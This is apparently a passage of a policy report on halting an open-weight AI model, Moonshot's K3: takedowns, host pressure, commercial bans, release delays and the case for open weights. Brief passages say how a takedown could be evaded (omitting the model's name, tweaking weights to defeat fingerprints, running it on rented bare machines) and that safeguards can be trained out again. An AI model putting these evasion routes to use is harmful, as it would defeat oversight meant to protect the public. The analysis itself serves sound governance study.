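Removing files from download sites is fast and cheap. Hugging Face can disable a page in minutes, as it did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on hateful forum posts. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Removal makes a model harder for new users to get and interrupts downloads in progress. K3's files take about 21 minutes to download over a ten-gigabit connection and three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection.

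Downloads are so concentrated that a site would not need to inspect every model. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5% of Hugging Face's models account for 99.2% of its downloads. That is about 44,000 of nearly 3 million models, and an order against one model family would concern only a fraction of them. Many people who publish a modified model also name the original, which makes the modified version easy to find. But someone trying to evade the order would leave the name out and alter the weights slightly to defeat a fingerprint check. The site would also have no control over file-sharing networks or download sites in other countries.

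Action against large hosts would probably reduce use the most, because few customers can run a model of K3's size themselves. Axios reports in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that open-weight Chinese models held the top five places in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach models on other companies' servers. 张 (2026) reports in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius, Baseten and DigitalOcean were ready to run K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights. NVIDIA also offers the model as a trial service (NVIDIA, 2026).

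These hosts can remove a single model from sale, and they are much easier to compel than an anonymous downloader because they have lawyers and bank accounts. But a competent engineer could instead load the weights onto rented bare machines in perhaps a day, and the cloud provider might not notice.

A ban on commercial use would extend the halt to businesses that run their own copies. Auditors, insurers and customers would help enforce it, since few companies want to depend on an illegal product. Criminals would ignore it, and foreign governments might too. The developer usually cannot impose such a ban through its license after release. K3, for example, has a modified MIT license, and the standard MIT license has no clause for withdrawing permission. The ban would have to come from legislation or a regulator, and most available laws do not provide for one.

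An authority can also halt the next version before anyone publishes its weights. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released the weights twelve days later. Until then, one company could have kept the model closed. K3 had a similar interval of about ten days in July. If developers made this delay a regular practice, outside testers could use the time to look for dangerous abilities. They would need the weights for some of that work, because they cannot use a public service to check how easily somebody could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

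Halting the developer's next version would not prevent others from improving the version already published. K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training, which raised the model's score on one of Moonshot AI's own coding tests from 55.95% to 61.2%. Another company with enough chips could train K3 further without Moonshot's help, and Moonshot could not stop it.

Safeguards inside the weights are included in every copy, whereas a filter on the developer's servers protects only the developer's service. Moonshot says it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by cutting hacking data before the release (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That should make casual misuse harder, but someone with suitable data could try to teach the model those skills again.

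Researchers have proposed models that run only on certain hardware, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere, and models that resist retraining. Barnett and colleagues rate both ideas as low in technological readiness, meaning that neither has a working prototype. They see no technical obstacle to limiting open releases or giving selected users controlled access. They consider such limits essential to most plans for a halt, because models could become impossible to control once their weights spread. They would prefer to leave personal computers alone, but warn that authorities might have to monitor those too if sufficiently dangerous models spread.

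### The case for open release

The June 2026 order gave foreign customers a strong reason to prefer open weights. A Canadian hospital that had built a service on Fable lost that service within hours because of a dispute between an American company and the American government. It would have kept the service if it had been using its own copy of K3. For a country without a leading AI developer, open weights may be the only protection against another government's decision to switch off the models it uses.

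李 reports that Moonshot also argues that open weights spread the benefits of advanced AI and give users more control over their data, more privacy and real ownership. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. Commercial developers had little reason to offer either service. Open models can also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face had to use one against OpenAI's agents.

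On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights prematurely. By July 28, it had 133 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to 张. Many of the signatories sell chips or computing power and profit when more people run their own models, so their support is weak evidence that open release is safe, though their argument may still be right. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban over the summer and declined to impose one.

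The independence that protects the Canadian hospital also protects a criminal group with the same file. Supporters of open release can reasonably accept this as long as open models add little to what criminals can already do, and so far the most capable models have usually been closed. But open models lag behind closed ones by only about four months, so an ability that justifies halting a closed model today may soon be available for download. A developer that delays a release by three weeks for testing can still publish the weights if the fears prove unfounded, but an interim halt cannot undo a release if they prove justified.
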